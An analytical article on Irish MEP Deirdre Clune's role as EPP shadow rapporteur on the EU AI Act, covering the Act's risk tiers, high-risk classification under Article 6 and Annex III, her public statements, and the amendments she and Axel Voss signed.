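# Deirdre Clune on the EU AI Act's risk tiers and high-risk classification

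## Clune's role and how the AI Act sorts systems by risk

Deirdre Clune is an Irish Fine Gael politician who sat in the European Parliament until July 2024. She was one of two members who negotiated the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act on behalf of the European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's centre-right group. The AI Act became law in 2024 and was the first binding regulation anywhere to cover AI across all sectors. It sorts AI systems into levels by the risk they pose and regulates each level differently, so much of the political argument over the Act was about which uses belong at which level and who decides. Clune took part in that argument from 2021 until the final vote.

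### Clune's offices

Clune was born in Cork in 1959, qualified as a civil engineer in 1980 and worked for several engineering firms, including Arup. She later sat in both houses of the Irish parliament and served as Lord Mayor of Cork. The EPP Group's *Deirdre CLUNE* page lists her as a member of the European Parliament "since 2014", without mentioning a break in 2019 and 2020. The 2019 to 2024 term opened in July 2019, and the European Parliament's *Deirdre CLUNE* profile says she took her seat on 1 February 2020. The break came before the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed more than a year after she returned.

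Within days of returning, she joined the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), and she stayed on it until she left. When a bill reaches the Parliament, the responsible committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's position and leads its negotiations. Each political group then names a shadow rapporteur to follow the bill and negotiate compromises. In November 2021, IMCO alone had provisional charge of the AI Act. That month, *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, listed the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei as rapporteur and Clune as the EPP's only shadow rapporteur.

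The Parliament later gave the file jointly to IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). This added a second rapporteur, the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, and a second EPP shadow, the German member Axel Voss. The updated briefing, *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), lists both rapporteurs and both EPP shadows. Clune also shadowed the bill in the environment committee, where she was a substitute member. That committee's April 2022 opinion, drafted by Susana Solís Pérez, covered the parts of the bill that touched its field.

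The EPP Group's *World's first rules governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a press release from the day after the final vote, wrongly calls Clune the "lead lawmaker for the drafting of the EU's AI Act". Benifei and Tudorache held that job. Their names are on the title page of the *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022) and in the minutes of the plenary vote, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Parltrack's *7 Shadow reports of Deirdre CLUNE*, a list drawn from parliamentary records, also shows the AI Act report with the same two men as its authors.

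Five days later, *Regulating artificial intelligence* (Clune, 2024), a sponsored article in the Irish Times, described Clune more accurately as "lead negotiator on the AI Act for the EPP Group". In the Irish Examiner's copy of the article, she calls herself "one of the leading negotiators", which is fair.

A rapporteur writes the draft that everyone else works on, while a shadow rapporteur negotiates over that draft, with leverage that comes largely from the votes behind her. Clune's group, the EPP, was the largest in the Parliament, with 178 members. But a shadow's influence is hard to trace, and few lines of the final law can be attributed to Clune alone.

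### Four levels of regulation

The Act prohibits some practices outright, such as building a facial recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. The Commission proposed four such bans in 2021, and the final text had eight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

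High-risk AI systems are the tier below banned ones, and the Act allows them on the market only if they meet set requirements. Software that screens job applicants is a typical example. The next tier covers systems that have transparency duties because they could deceive people. Chatbot users, for instance, must know that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, face no new obligations, but existing law, such as the EU's data protection rules, still applies to them.

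The Commission draws these levels as a pyramid, which is helpful but slightly misleading. Transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants could fall under both sets of rules. General-purpose AI models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks, fall outside the pyramid and have their own rules, with extra duties for models that could pose systemic risks. The Parliament's 2023 text used the term "foundation models". The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computing work.

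Madiega explains that whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the function it performs and how people are meant to use it. The underlying technique does not determine the classification. The same language model could be part of both a spam filter and a recruitment tool, but only the recruitment tool would be a candidate for high-risk status.

### Two routes to high-risk status

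Article 6 of the Act sets out the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives its wording as adopted in 2024. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what it is used for.

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must either be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or be a safety component of one. Second, those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. The route therefore relies on lawmakers' earlier decisions about which products are dangerous enough to need an independent check.

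The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, for example, software that detects a passenger caught in the doors would be a safety component, but software that only shortens waiting times would not, unless its failure could hurt someone. A product also doesn't meet the second condition if it needs an outside assessment solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as possible radio interference.

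The other route to high-risk classification is Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk by default, but it is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm. Because no earlier safety law determined what belonged on the list, lawmakers had to decide for themselves which uses of AI threaten people's rights or livelihoods enough to include. That left much more room for politics than the product route did.

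### What follows from the classification

A company that develops a high-risk AI system and markets it under its own name is, in the Act's language, its provider. Most of the work falls on providers, who must:

- run a risk management process that identifies and reduces the system's risks;
- train and test the system on data that meets quality criteria;
- write technical documentation from which authorities can check compliance;
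- design the system so that it logs its own use and people can oversee it;
- make it accurate, robust and secure against attack;
- maintain a quality management system in proportion to the size of the firm;
- complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market, and enter Annex III systems in an EU database;
- monitor the system once it is in use, and correct it where necessary.

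A system that falls just outside the high-risk category escapes most of these obligations. If the filter exempts a system listed in Annex III, the provider must still document its assessment that the system is not high-risk and register the system in the EU database. The provider may also follow a voluntary code of conduct. These requirements are still much lighter than those for high-risk systems, which gives companies a strong reason to want their products classified outside the category.

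The economic cost of the proposed Act is disputed. Madiega cites a study by the Centre for Data Innovation, which estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Experts at the Centre for European Policy Studies and other economists challenged these figures. Madiega's briefing describes the Centre for Data Innovation as representing large online platforms, so its total is better read as one side's estimate.

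The boundary of the high-risk category also matters to people affected by AI decisions. The European Parliament's announcement of the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, mentions a right to an explanation of decisions that are based on high-risk AI systems and affect a person's rights. If the software used to reject a job applicant is not high-risk, the applicant cannot rely on that right.

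Some critics doubted that the requirements would have much effect even on systems classified as high-risk. For most Annex III uses, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and outside bodies are involved mainly in biometrics. While the Act was still a proposal, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that providers could simply declare most high-risk systems compliant. Nathalie Smuha and colleagues recommended exploring independent checks for some of these systems before deployment. These objections concern enforcement and do not settle which systems should count as high-risk.

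None of the provider duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. The European Union therefore moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for the product route. Systems on the market by then will mostly come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

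### How the bill became law

A shadow rapporteur does much of her work between the draft report and the committee vote. Members of the lead committees on the AI Act tabled more than 3,300 amendments, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022), and the rapporteurs and shadows had to turn them into a text that a majority could accept. The committees adopted the result in May 2023, as Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reported.

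The full Parliament followed with its vote in June. The trilogue, in which Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate the final text of a law, was due to begin that evening, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Agence Europe reported that the last round took more than 37 hours. Parliament held its final vote three months after that round, according to DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024).

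| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | Madiega |
| 20 April 2022 | Rapporteurs' draft report | Benifei and Tudorache |
| June 2022 | Amendments in the lead committees | Table.Media |
| 11 May 2023 | Committee vote: 84 to 7, 12 abstentions | Agence Europe |
| 14 June 2023 | Plenary vote on the negotiating position: 499 to 28, 93 abstentions | IAPP |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement with the Council | Agence Europe |
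| 13 March 2024 | Final plenary vote: 523 to 46, 49 abstentions | European Parliament, DW |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | Madiega |

### Three kinds of evidence for her views

There is evidence of Clune's involvement at several of these stages, but it is not all of the same kind. Her statements are the most direct evidence of her views, or at least of the views she wanted an audience to hear, though they vary in quality. A recorded speech gives her exact words, while a news report may give only a paraphrase, as when Agence Europe placed her among the members who wanted some of the bill's definitions reworked. Press releases and sponsored articles are publicity, and the "lead lawmaker" label is a reason to read them with some care. Public statements also tend to be general. Clune's support for regulating by risk, for example, is compatible with almost any opinion about what belongs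 in Annex III.

The amendments she signed are much more precise. Each one records the exact wording she was prepared to sign on a given date, down to the deletion of a single phrase. They are weaker evidence of why she proposed a change or whether she would have insisted on it, because members often ask for more than they expect to get. When several members sign an amendment together, the signatures also do not show whose idea it was or how strongly each of them felt about it.

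Texts that the EPP or the Parliament adopted show the outcome of bargaining. The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement records that the committees' version of May 2023 put the recommender systems of social media platforms with more than 45 million users on the high-risk list. Clune was a shadow rapporteur on that text, but the text alone does not show whether she wanted the addition, opposed it, or accepted it in exchange for something she cared about more. The EPP Group published her statement of March 2024 with a notice that the views in it were those of the national delegation and did not always reflect the group's, so it cannot be taken as EPP policy.

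## What Clune said in public about regulating by risk

Clune argued for risk-based rules before the Commission proposed the AI Act. On 14 April 2021, a week before the proposal, the Parliament's internal market committee voted on a report she had drafted about AI and European consumers. The Parliament produced the non-binding report on its own initiative to tell the Commission what members wanted from the coming laws.

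### The 2021 report on AI for consumers

The report's full title, as given by IEU Monitoring, a service that follows EU affairs, begins with "Shaping the digital future of Europe" and names two aims, removing barriers in the digital single market and "improving the use of AI for European consumers". In a press release from the morning of the vote, *Make Europe frontrunner in Artificial Intelligence rules* (2021), the EPP Group summed up the report's message, that rules for AI should be "human centric, risk-based and balanced". It also listed members' requests, including high ethical standards, legal certainty for developers and users, less red tape and a less fragmented digital market.

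Clune's quotes in the release are mostly about trust and investment. "For AI to be successful in Europe, it needs to be trusted," she said, and she asked for "room for innovation" for businesses and start-ups.

Her reasoning seems to have been roughly that people are more likely to use an AI system if they believe it is safe, and companies are more willing to invest if they know the rules in advance. Good regulation would therefore make the market for AI bigger, as long as complying with it didn't cost too much. She made versions of this argument for the next three years.

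The full Parliament debated her report on 19 May 2021. Parltrack's *54 Plenary speeches of Deirdre CLUNE* shows that she spoke in that debate and in another, on AI in a digital age, on 3 May 2022. The second debate was about a report by Axel Voss, her fellow EPP negotiator, who is named beside the item on the contents page of the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2022). Parltrack's list gives only titles and dates, so it shows that she took part but not what she argued.

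### A complaint about definitions

Eight days after the second debate, the two lead committees discussed the rapporteurs' draft of the AI Act. The rapporteur Dragoş Tudorache defended a very broad definition of AI, arguing that a narrow one would leave loopholes for companies. Clune wanted some of the definitions reconsidered. Agence Europe quoted her as saying that people in industry and academia found the interpretation "complicated" and that "this should be reviewed".

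This remark is mild, but it is her most critical on record about the bill. She passed on other people's complaints, and the report of the debate does not specify which definitions she meant or whether she wanted them narrower.

The definition of AI affects classification because a program that falls outside it has no risk level under the Act. A narrower definition would therefore shrink the high-risk category even if the list of high-risk uses stayed the same. Voss was more direct in the same debate, saying that lawmakers should concentrate on autonomous systems.

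A year later, Clune praised the Parliament in plenary for matching its definition of AI to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body made up mainly of rich democracies. She presented this as a sign of openness to Europe's international partners. If the definition of AI was what she wanted reviewed in 2022, she got that review.

### Her case for the bill in 2023

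The committees adopted their version of the Act on 11 May 2023, and that morning the EPP Group published a statement, *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks* (2023). In it, Clune described the bill as a possible global standard and explained two of its risk levels. High-risk AI would have to meet "technical fairness and safety requirements", and the EU would prohibit uses with an unacceptable risk. Her example of a prohibited use was social scoring, or rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse because of the score.

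She gave a fuller version when she spoke for her group in the debate on 13 June 2023, the day before the plenary vote. The European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023) is the Irish-language edition of the debate record. Clune told members that the Act "takes a risk-based approach". High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on fairness, transparency and safety, and the Act would ban systems that posed an unacceptable risk.

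Clune's three words, transparency, safety and fairness, loosely summarize the requirements. Transparency and safety correspond fairly well to the duties on documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Fairness is harder to match because no single duty on providers has that name. The closest is probably the rule that training data must meet quality criteria.

Clune then said that "an ambitious regime to support innovation" underpinned the whole bill, and she singled out regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. In her view they would steer development towards safe and responsible systems in the areas where AI offers Europe the most value. A sandbox helps a company, especially a small one without a legal department, find out what the rules require while the product is still easy to change. Sandboxes therefore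 suit someone who wants strict requirements but also wants start-ups to survive them, since a system that goes through one stays at the same risk level.

At the end of the speech she returned to trust, saying the law would build "public trust and certainty" through a body to oversee the rules and openness about AI systems.

Clune's support for regulating by risk did not set her apart, so it reveals little about her own views. Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, speaking for the Commission, both praised the approach in the same debate, as did the Maltese social democrat Josianne Cutajar. Members who disagreed sharply about facial recognition could all agree that more dangerous systems deserve stricter rules.

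The argument from trust is a good reason to have rules, but it also fails to establish how many systems they should cover. One could argue for a long list of high-risk uses if rules lead people to trust AI in more areas of life, or for a short list if compliance costs hold back innovation. Clune used both ideas, often in the same speech, and did not explain in public how she would weigh them against each other. She also offered no evidence that regulation increases the use of AI, which is plausible but far from obvious.

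She also discussed the Act on Irish radio. Newstalk's *EU Parliament votes in favour of regulating AI* (2023) is an interview from 16 June 2023, two days after the plenary vote, and its *MEPs approve new EU artificial intelligence legislation* (2024) is an interview from the day of the final vote. The station published both as audio, with short descriptions that do not quote her.

### Transparency for foundation models

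Clune was most specific about foundation models. These are hard to fit into a law that classifies systems by purpose, because they have no single purpose. Rapporteur Brando Benifei reminded members in June 2023 that the Commission's 2021 proposal had left out systems like ChatGPT. In May 2022 Tudorache assured vendors of general-purpose systems that they would bear no regulatory burden. A year later he admitted that generative AI had surprised him.

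In the May 2023 release, Clune said that the EPP had wanted to deal with these models "from the start" and that she was "extremely pleased" to see the group's proposal in the text. She was claiming credit for her party, but others shared the credit more widely. Tudorache spoke of overwhelming consensus among the political groups, and Breton later called the rules an initiative of the Parliament, its rapporteurs and its shadow rapporteurs. Clune was a shadow rapporteur, so she had some part in it, but neither man singled out her or the EPP.

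In the June speech she said she wanted transparency from the developers of these models, calling it "the absolute minimum that we need to offer here." She said the public must be able to tell when a human did not make a piece of content. She also said developers must share information, including how they trained and built their models, with the providers who use them.

The second demand, which Clune described in the May release as "the sharing of necessary information along the AI value chain", connects foundation models to the high-risk rules. Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on top of a large company's model. The small firm is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must document the system, test it and show that the data was good enough. It can hardly do that if the large company won't explain what went into the model.

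The rapporteurs' first draft put some systems that write articles on the high-risk list. In June 2023 the liberal negotiator Svenja Hahn told the plenary that members had chosen quality standards for generative AI instead of bans or high-risk status. Clune did not comment on that choice in her speech, though her emphasis on transparency fits it well.

She spoke again on 13 July 2023 in a debate on international rules for generative AI. Agence Europe noted that the Commission was seeking a global deal on AI at the time. Parltrack lists only the title of her speech.

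The negotiators reached agreement late on 8 December. In the EPP Group's *New EU rules for Artificial intelligence allow for innovation and regulate risks* (2023), issued shortly before midnight, Clune gave her clearest answer to the objection that rules for these models would hold Europe back. She said that regulating them "is not inherently anti-innovation" and that clear guidelines and oversight could make AI more reliable, encourage responsible development and attract investment. This is her argument from 2021 applied to a new technology. The word "inherently" allows that badly designed rules could do harm, but she did not say what such rules would look like.

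The final Act went further than Clune's absolute minimum by adding duties on systemic risk for the most powerful models. In her March 2024 statements, she mentioned the transparency rules for companies developing large language models but not these extra duties.

In March 2025, when she was no longer an MEP, Clune and seven others who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for it. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) was about a draft code of practice for the companies behind these models. The draft made it voluntary for the companies to assess certain risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

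The signatories objected that the drafters had confused two questions: which models are powerful or widespread enough to pose systemic risk, and which risks the provider of such a model has to examine. They insisted that those risks had always included risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and called the draft's narrower reading "dangerous" and "undemocratic".

The letter is stronger than anything in Clune's own speeches, but its wording can't be treated as hers because it was signed jointly by people from four political groups and a former Spanish minister. It does show she was willing to put her name to a broad reading of the risks these companies must assess. The letter concerns general-purpose models and doesn't cover Annex III.

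### How Voss differed

Voss signed the same letter, which is a little surprising because he and Clune had sounded so different while the Act was going through Parliament. In the May 2023 release in which Clune welcomed the high-risk requirements, Voss complained that some people had a "fear-driven approach to AI" that was stifling the technology's opportunities.

Voss developed the complaint in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023. He was officially speaking for the Legal Affairs Committee, which had given an opinion on the bill, while Clune spoke for the EPP. He thanked his colleagues for the compromise but said the project was still too unbalanced. He recalled that in 2020 the Commission had promised both an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust". He said that only trust was left in the proposal, along with ideas that were often driven by fear, and asked how Europe was supposed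 to catch up with the world's leaders in AI that way.

The two EPP negotiators disagreed about what trust would do for Europe. Clune saw trust as the way to get AI widely used, while Voss thought lawmakers had pursued it at the expense of competitiveness. He wanted timely technical standards, fewer overlaps with other digital laws, better training data and more exemptions for small companies. Clune's remedy in the same debate was the sandbox, which helps companies comply without exempting them from the rules.

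Voss also spoke more openly than Clune about the high-risk category itself. In an interview early in the process, Mangin's *AI Act, Axel Voss fears impact of GDPR*, he said he favoured "narrowing the scope" because not every embedded AI system is harmful. Clune did not ask for this in her plenary speeches of June 2023 and March 2024 or in the group's press releases.

The public record supports only a difference of emphasis between Clune and Voss, and it cannot show whether Clune privately shared his wish for a narrower category. Clune was speaking for her whole group on the eve of a vote, so she had good reason to sound positive. Voss was speaking for another committee and was freer to complain. They also agreed on a good deal, including the need for rules and concern about small firms.

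### March 2024 and what she left out

The same contrast appeared on 12 March 2024, the day before the final vote. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), Voss told members that the Act would be right for a leading AI nation, which Europe was not. He warned the EU against becoming the world's parking-ticket office. He said the EPP thought the law sensible only if further measures followed, such as quick guidelines and better access to data.

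Clune spoke for the EPP later in the debate and attached no such condition, although she called implementation "the crucial task". She described the Act as a historic step that would protect fundamental rights and give companies legal certainty and a level playing field. The speech is warmer and less precise than the one from June, and she did not use the word "risk" in it. She listed "discriminatory algorithms" among the things the Act bans, which is not quite right. The Act prohibits some practices that can discriminate, such as social scoring, but it deals with bias in recruitment or credit software mainly through the requirements for high-risk systems.

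Two days later she returned to risk, saying in a press release from the EPP Group's Irish delegation that she had "always" held that a risk-based approach must be "the bedrock for regulating AI". Her group's description of the 2021 report supports that claim. She said the Act aimed to protect users, promote innovation and encourage people to take up safe AI, and that Europe could not let AI grow in an "unrestricted and unfettered manner".

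Clune reused much of this wording on 19 March in a paid feature in the Irish Times, so the release and the article are best treated as one statement published more than once. In the article, she also noted that Google, Microsoft and Meta accepted the need for regulation, and wrote that certainty "helps the uptake of AI within society". She called setting a gold standard for regulation while also building a technological lead "a fine balancing act".

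Her examples in these two texts come from outside the high-risk category. She mentioned chatbots and deepfakes, which are subject to transparency duties, and the scraping of facial images, which the Act bans. Her article does not mention high-risk systems, even though most of the Act's obligations apply to them.

In her June 2023 speech, Clune said of high-risk systems only that "if an AI system is high risk", it must meet the requirements. She did not tell members how a system is classified as high-risk. Annex III and the significant-risk filter determine this for the listed uses, but she mentioned neither in that speech or in any of her three statements of March 2024.

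Lack of time may be part of the reason, since the June speech is only about 350 words long, but other members discussed the subject that day. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member who had drafted the culture committee's opinion, welcomed the high-risk label for software that monitors students during exams. Kateřina Konečná, speaking for the Left group, objected that the text would no longer automatically treat AI that assesses job applicants as high-risk. Clune, who had helped negotiate that text, neither defended nor criticised the change.

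## What belongs on the high-risk list

The amendments that EPP members tabled in June 2022 are better evidence than Clune's speeches of which uses of AI she thought should count as high-risk. Clune signed some of them and probably many more, but she did not explain them publicly. When the lead committees discussed the amendments on 30 June, Voss spoke, but the minutes do not list Clune among the speakers (European Parliament, 2022).

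### The list from 2021 to 2024

The Commission's 2021 proposal described 21 uses of AI in eight areas. The 2024 Act kept the areas and describes 25 uses.

| Area | 2021 proposal | Main changes in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, live or from recordings | Adds emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive traits; leaves out checks that people are who they claim to be |
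| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply | Adds critical digital infrastructure |
| Education | Admissions and the assessment of students | Adds exam monitoring and decisions on the level of education a person can get |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring of staff | Covers job advertisements only if they are targeted |
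| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scoring and the dispatch of emergency services | Adds life and health insurance and emergency patient triage; leaves out detection of financial fraud |
| Law enforcement | Seven uses, including lie detectors, crime prediction and crime analytics | Drops crime analytics and deepfake detection; bans some crime prediction |
| Migration and borders | Lie detectors, risk assessments, document checks, and asylum and visa applications | Drops document checks; adds systems that detect or identify people |
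| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to research and apply the law | Adds out-of-court dispute resolution and systems for influencing elections |

Several of the additions began with the rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache. In the European Parliament's draft report of April 2022, they proposed listing systems that parties and candidates use to influence voters, systems that shape children's development, and systems that write articles readers could mistake for human work. They also added patient triage and decisions on who can get health or life insurance. The entries on voters, triage and insurance reached the final Act in some form. The entry on children did not, and AI-written articles came under the transparency duties instead.

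The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 and later printed in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024) also listed uses that were later removed. These included software that forecasts migration and the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms.

### Who signed the June 2022 amendments

Parltrack lists 511 amendments to the AI Act for Clune. Across all her files, it lists Voss and Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian EPP member, as her most frequent co-signatories. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 491 amendments for Voss and includes their wording, but not who else signed them.

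The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023), dated three days before the committee vote, gives some of the missing names. Clune's name is on every amendment that Voss tabled to the articles on the Act's scope and to Article 6, the classification rule, so she probably signed most of the others too. But her signature is unconfirmed on the amendments to Annex III and to the recitals (the opening paragraphs that explain a law's reasons), so it is safer to attribute those to Voss.

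Few of these amendments were likely to get a separate vote. The negotiators had prepared compromise texts, and once the committees adopted a compromise on a group of articles, the separate amendments to those articles fell without a vote. An idea could survive only in the compromise text, which did not name who had proposed it. A match between an amendment's wording and the final Act is therefore weak evidence of who was responsible, especially where the Council had proposed something similar.

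### Changes to the Act's scope

In May 2022 Clune asked for some of the bill's definitions to be reviewed. A month later she, Voss and Maydell signed an amendment that replaced the Commission's definition of AI, which covered software made with certain techniques, with one close to the OECD's, which described a "machine-based system" operating with some degree of autonomy. The definition of AI was therefore very probably one of those she wanted reviewed.

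Voss's reason, given in his recital on the same subject, is that the definition should match internationally accepted ones and separate AI from more transparent methods such as logistic regression. Banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, so on Voss's reading a credit model built on it might have fallen outside the Act altogether. The Parliament's text and the final Act both moved towards the OECD definition, but neither names logistic regression as an exception.

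Clune also signed a much broader exemption, which would have lifted all the high-risk rules for AI systems that businesses use among themselves and that "do not directly impact natural persons". The amendment has no stated reason, though Voss asks in one of his recitals for a predictable and proportionate environment for low-risk industrial AI.

A provider could have used the word "directly" to argue that software for balancing pressure in a gas network was exempt, because one business supplies it to another and it affects no household until it fails. Yet Annex III lists gas supply because failures there endanger people. Neither the Parliament's text nor the final Act contains the exemption.

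Another scope amendment that Clune signed exempted research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Both later texts contain a version of it, and the final Act adds that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

### Products and medical devices

For the product route, the Commission's test depended on whether a product needed an outside assessment. Clune, Voss and Maydell proposed a stricter test, under which that assessment would have to concern essential safety requirements and EU safety law would also have to classify the system as high-risk or something equivalent.

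For example, EU law requires outside assessment for medium-risk medical devices as well as high-risk ones, as Voss's version of recital 31 states. AI in a medium-risk device would therefore have been high-risk under the Commission's rule, but probably not under the rule Clune signed.

The European Parliament's voting list shows that the three EPP members and four Greens tabled identical deletions of the Commission's condition on outside assessment. The EPP members' amendment replaced the condition with a stricter test. Without that test, the deletion would have widened the high-risk category to include every AI safety component in a listed product.

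Lawmakers did not adopt the stricter test in 2023 or 2024. The Digital Omnibus restored one element of it in 2026 by no longer counting outside assessments unrelated to health and safety. Clune had left the Parliament two years earlier, so the resemblance is not evidence that she influenced the change.

Voss also wanted to move the two EU laws on medical devices to a different part of the annex on product safety. The AI Act's requirements would then not have applied directly to these devices, and the EU would have had to add those requirements to medical-device law later. He argued in recital 27 that laws on medical devices and machinery already contained sufficient requirements.

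Parltrack shows that he tabled some of these changes twice in the same words, perhaps with different co-signatories. Clune's signature is unconfirmed. The Parliament and the final Act kept medical devices where the Commission had put them, but providers may combine the AI Act's testing and paperwork with what product safety law already requires, which is a milder form of alignment.

### Credit, fraud and identity checks

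Voss's boldest change to Annex III was to delete credit scoring. He gave no reason, and he did not amend the recital in which the Commission explained that credit scoring should be high-risk because it affects access to money and to essentials such as housing. If the deletion alone had been adopted, the law would have justified treating credit scoring as high-risk without listing it. This may have been an oversight, or the deletion may have been a starting point for negotiation. Clune's signature is again unconfirmed, and in her public statements on the Act she did not call for credit scoring to come off the list.

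The deletion failed, and the credit-scoring entry became wider in one respect. The Commission had exempted small providers that built credit-scoring systems for their own use, but the Parliament and the final Act removed that exemption.

The effort to exempt fraud prevention was more successful. Voss's new recital 17a said that systems for protecting consumers and preventing fraud "should not necessarily" count as high-risk, and his addition to recital 73 omitted that qualification. He argued that payment law already allows companies to process data to detect fraud, and that the AI Act should not weaken industry's incentive to build such tools. His argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a fraud detector that wrongly blocks a customer's account can do real harm.

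Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but can't create an exemption by themselves. The Parliament instead wrote an exemption into Annex III, where the credit-scoring entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The final Act keeps this exemption, which is narrower than Voss's wording. His could have been read to cover a public authority that searches for fraud among people on benefits.

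Voss's recital 33 would have taken biometric checks off the list when they are used to sign up customers remotely or verify a user through a device, such as when a bank's app compares a selfie with a passport photo. He explained that these systems compare one person with one record, whereas identification searches for a person among many. Both later texts exclude systems that only confirm a claimed identity.

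His rewritten biometrics entry went much further, covering remote identification only when it happened without the person's "expressed or implied consent" and led to legal effects or discrimination. A shop could have claimed implied consent from anyone who walked past a notice at the door. The Parliament did not accept these conditions, and the final Act does not include them.

### Work, utilities and policing

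The Commission's employment entry covered software for advertising vacancies, but Voss left that out. Choosing who sees a job advertisement can exclude people, as rejecting applicants does, because a person who never sees the advertisement can't apply. The Parliament and the final Act kept targeted advertisements on the list.

Voss also limited the entry on task allocation to systems that rely on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. The list would still cover a warehouse program that ranks workers by their past speed, but not one that sends the nearest free worker to a shelf. This limit is in the Parliament's text and the final Act, but the Council had also adopted it. Voss's version added a test of actual risk, an idea that Clune, Voss and Maydell also put into Article 6 for all of Annex III.

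Voss wanted to cover safety components for water, gas, heating and electricity only if their failure was "highly likely" to threaten supply imminently, but this threshold was not adopted. It is a strange threshold for safety equipment, which often matters because of failures that are unlikely but disastrous.

Voss proposed deleting crime analytics from the policing entries on the high-risk list. Crime analytics software searches large sets of data for unknown patterns or hidden relationships. The Parliament kept the entry in June 2023, but the final Act dropped it, as Voss and the Council had wanted.

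Clune is confirmed to have signed an amendment on the border between high-risk and banned systems. The Commission proposed to ban police from using facial recognition and similar methods to identify people in public places in real time, with exceptions. One exception covered threats to people's lives or physical safety. Clune, Voss and Maydell wanted to extend it to threats to health and critical infrastructure. Because remote identification was also on the high-risk list in Annex III, a wider exception would have moved some police uses from the banned tier to the high-risk tier.

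The Parliament instead adopted a ban on live identification without these exceptions. The final Act restored exceptions for police but did not include a general one for threats to infrastructure.

### Amendments that widened the list

Some of Voss's amendments would have brought more systems under the high-risk rules. He proposed extending the entry on courts to administrative bodies and to anyone working on behalf of a court or such a body. He also proposed covering contractors who assess, on behalf of the police, someone's risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim. The final Act covers systems used on behalf of courts and police. The Parliament's version of the entry on justice included administrative bodies, but the final version does not.

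His biometrics entry had conditions, but it expressly included sorting people into categories. The Commission had mentioned categorisation in its heading but listed only identification. In education, he added systems that "materially influence" admissions decisions, which would cover software that recommends candidates but leaves the final decision to a person. The Parliament used the same phrase, but the final entry on admissions does not.

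"Narrow" still fairly describes the package as a whole, because the additions mostly closed gaps in existing entries, while the deletions and exemptions would have removed whole groups of systems. It is less certain that the word describes Clune, because most of the evidence from Annex III depends on unconfirmed signatures.

### Who could extend the list

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law. Under the 2021 proposal, it could do so only within the annex's eight areas, and only for uses at least as risky as those already listed. Benifei and Tudorache wanted to remove the eight-area limit. The European Parliament's voting list shows identical amendments from Social Democrats, Greens, the Left and a group of French far-right members.

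Clune, Voss and Maydell kept that limit. They proposed that the Commission consult stakeholders before adding a use and that any added use pose a "serious" risk. The Parliament's text of June 2023 removed the limit, and the final Act restored it.

The three also signed additions to the factors the Commission must consider, not all of which would tend to shorten the list. One distinguished systems that give advice from those that make decisions, which would favour leaving advisory tools out. Others would have required the Commission to consider a system's autonomy, its potential for misuse, and its general capabilities "independent of its intended purpose". The last is surprising in a law that classifies systems by purpose, since it would have let the Commission consider what a system could do as well as what its provider meant it to do.

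All three factors were in the Parliament's text, but only autonomy is in the final Act. Voss separately proposed that the Commission weigh a system's benefits and be able to remove uses from the list, and the final Act allows both. It is unconfirmed whether Clune signed these two proposals.

### Too long or too short

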